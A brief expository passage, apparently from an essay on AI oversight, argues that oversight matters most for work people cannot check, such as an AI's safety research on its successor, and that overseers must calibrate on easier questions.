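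Oversight is most needed for work that people can't check, which is also where known answers are hardest to obtain. A company will soon learn whether a payment system has failed, but it may take years to learn whether an AI system's research on the safety of its successor was sound, and by then the company may have relied on it. In the meantime, the overseer has to calibrate on easier questions and judge, without direct evidence, whether the same correction holds for the harder ones.
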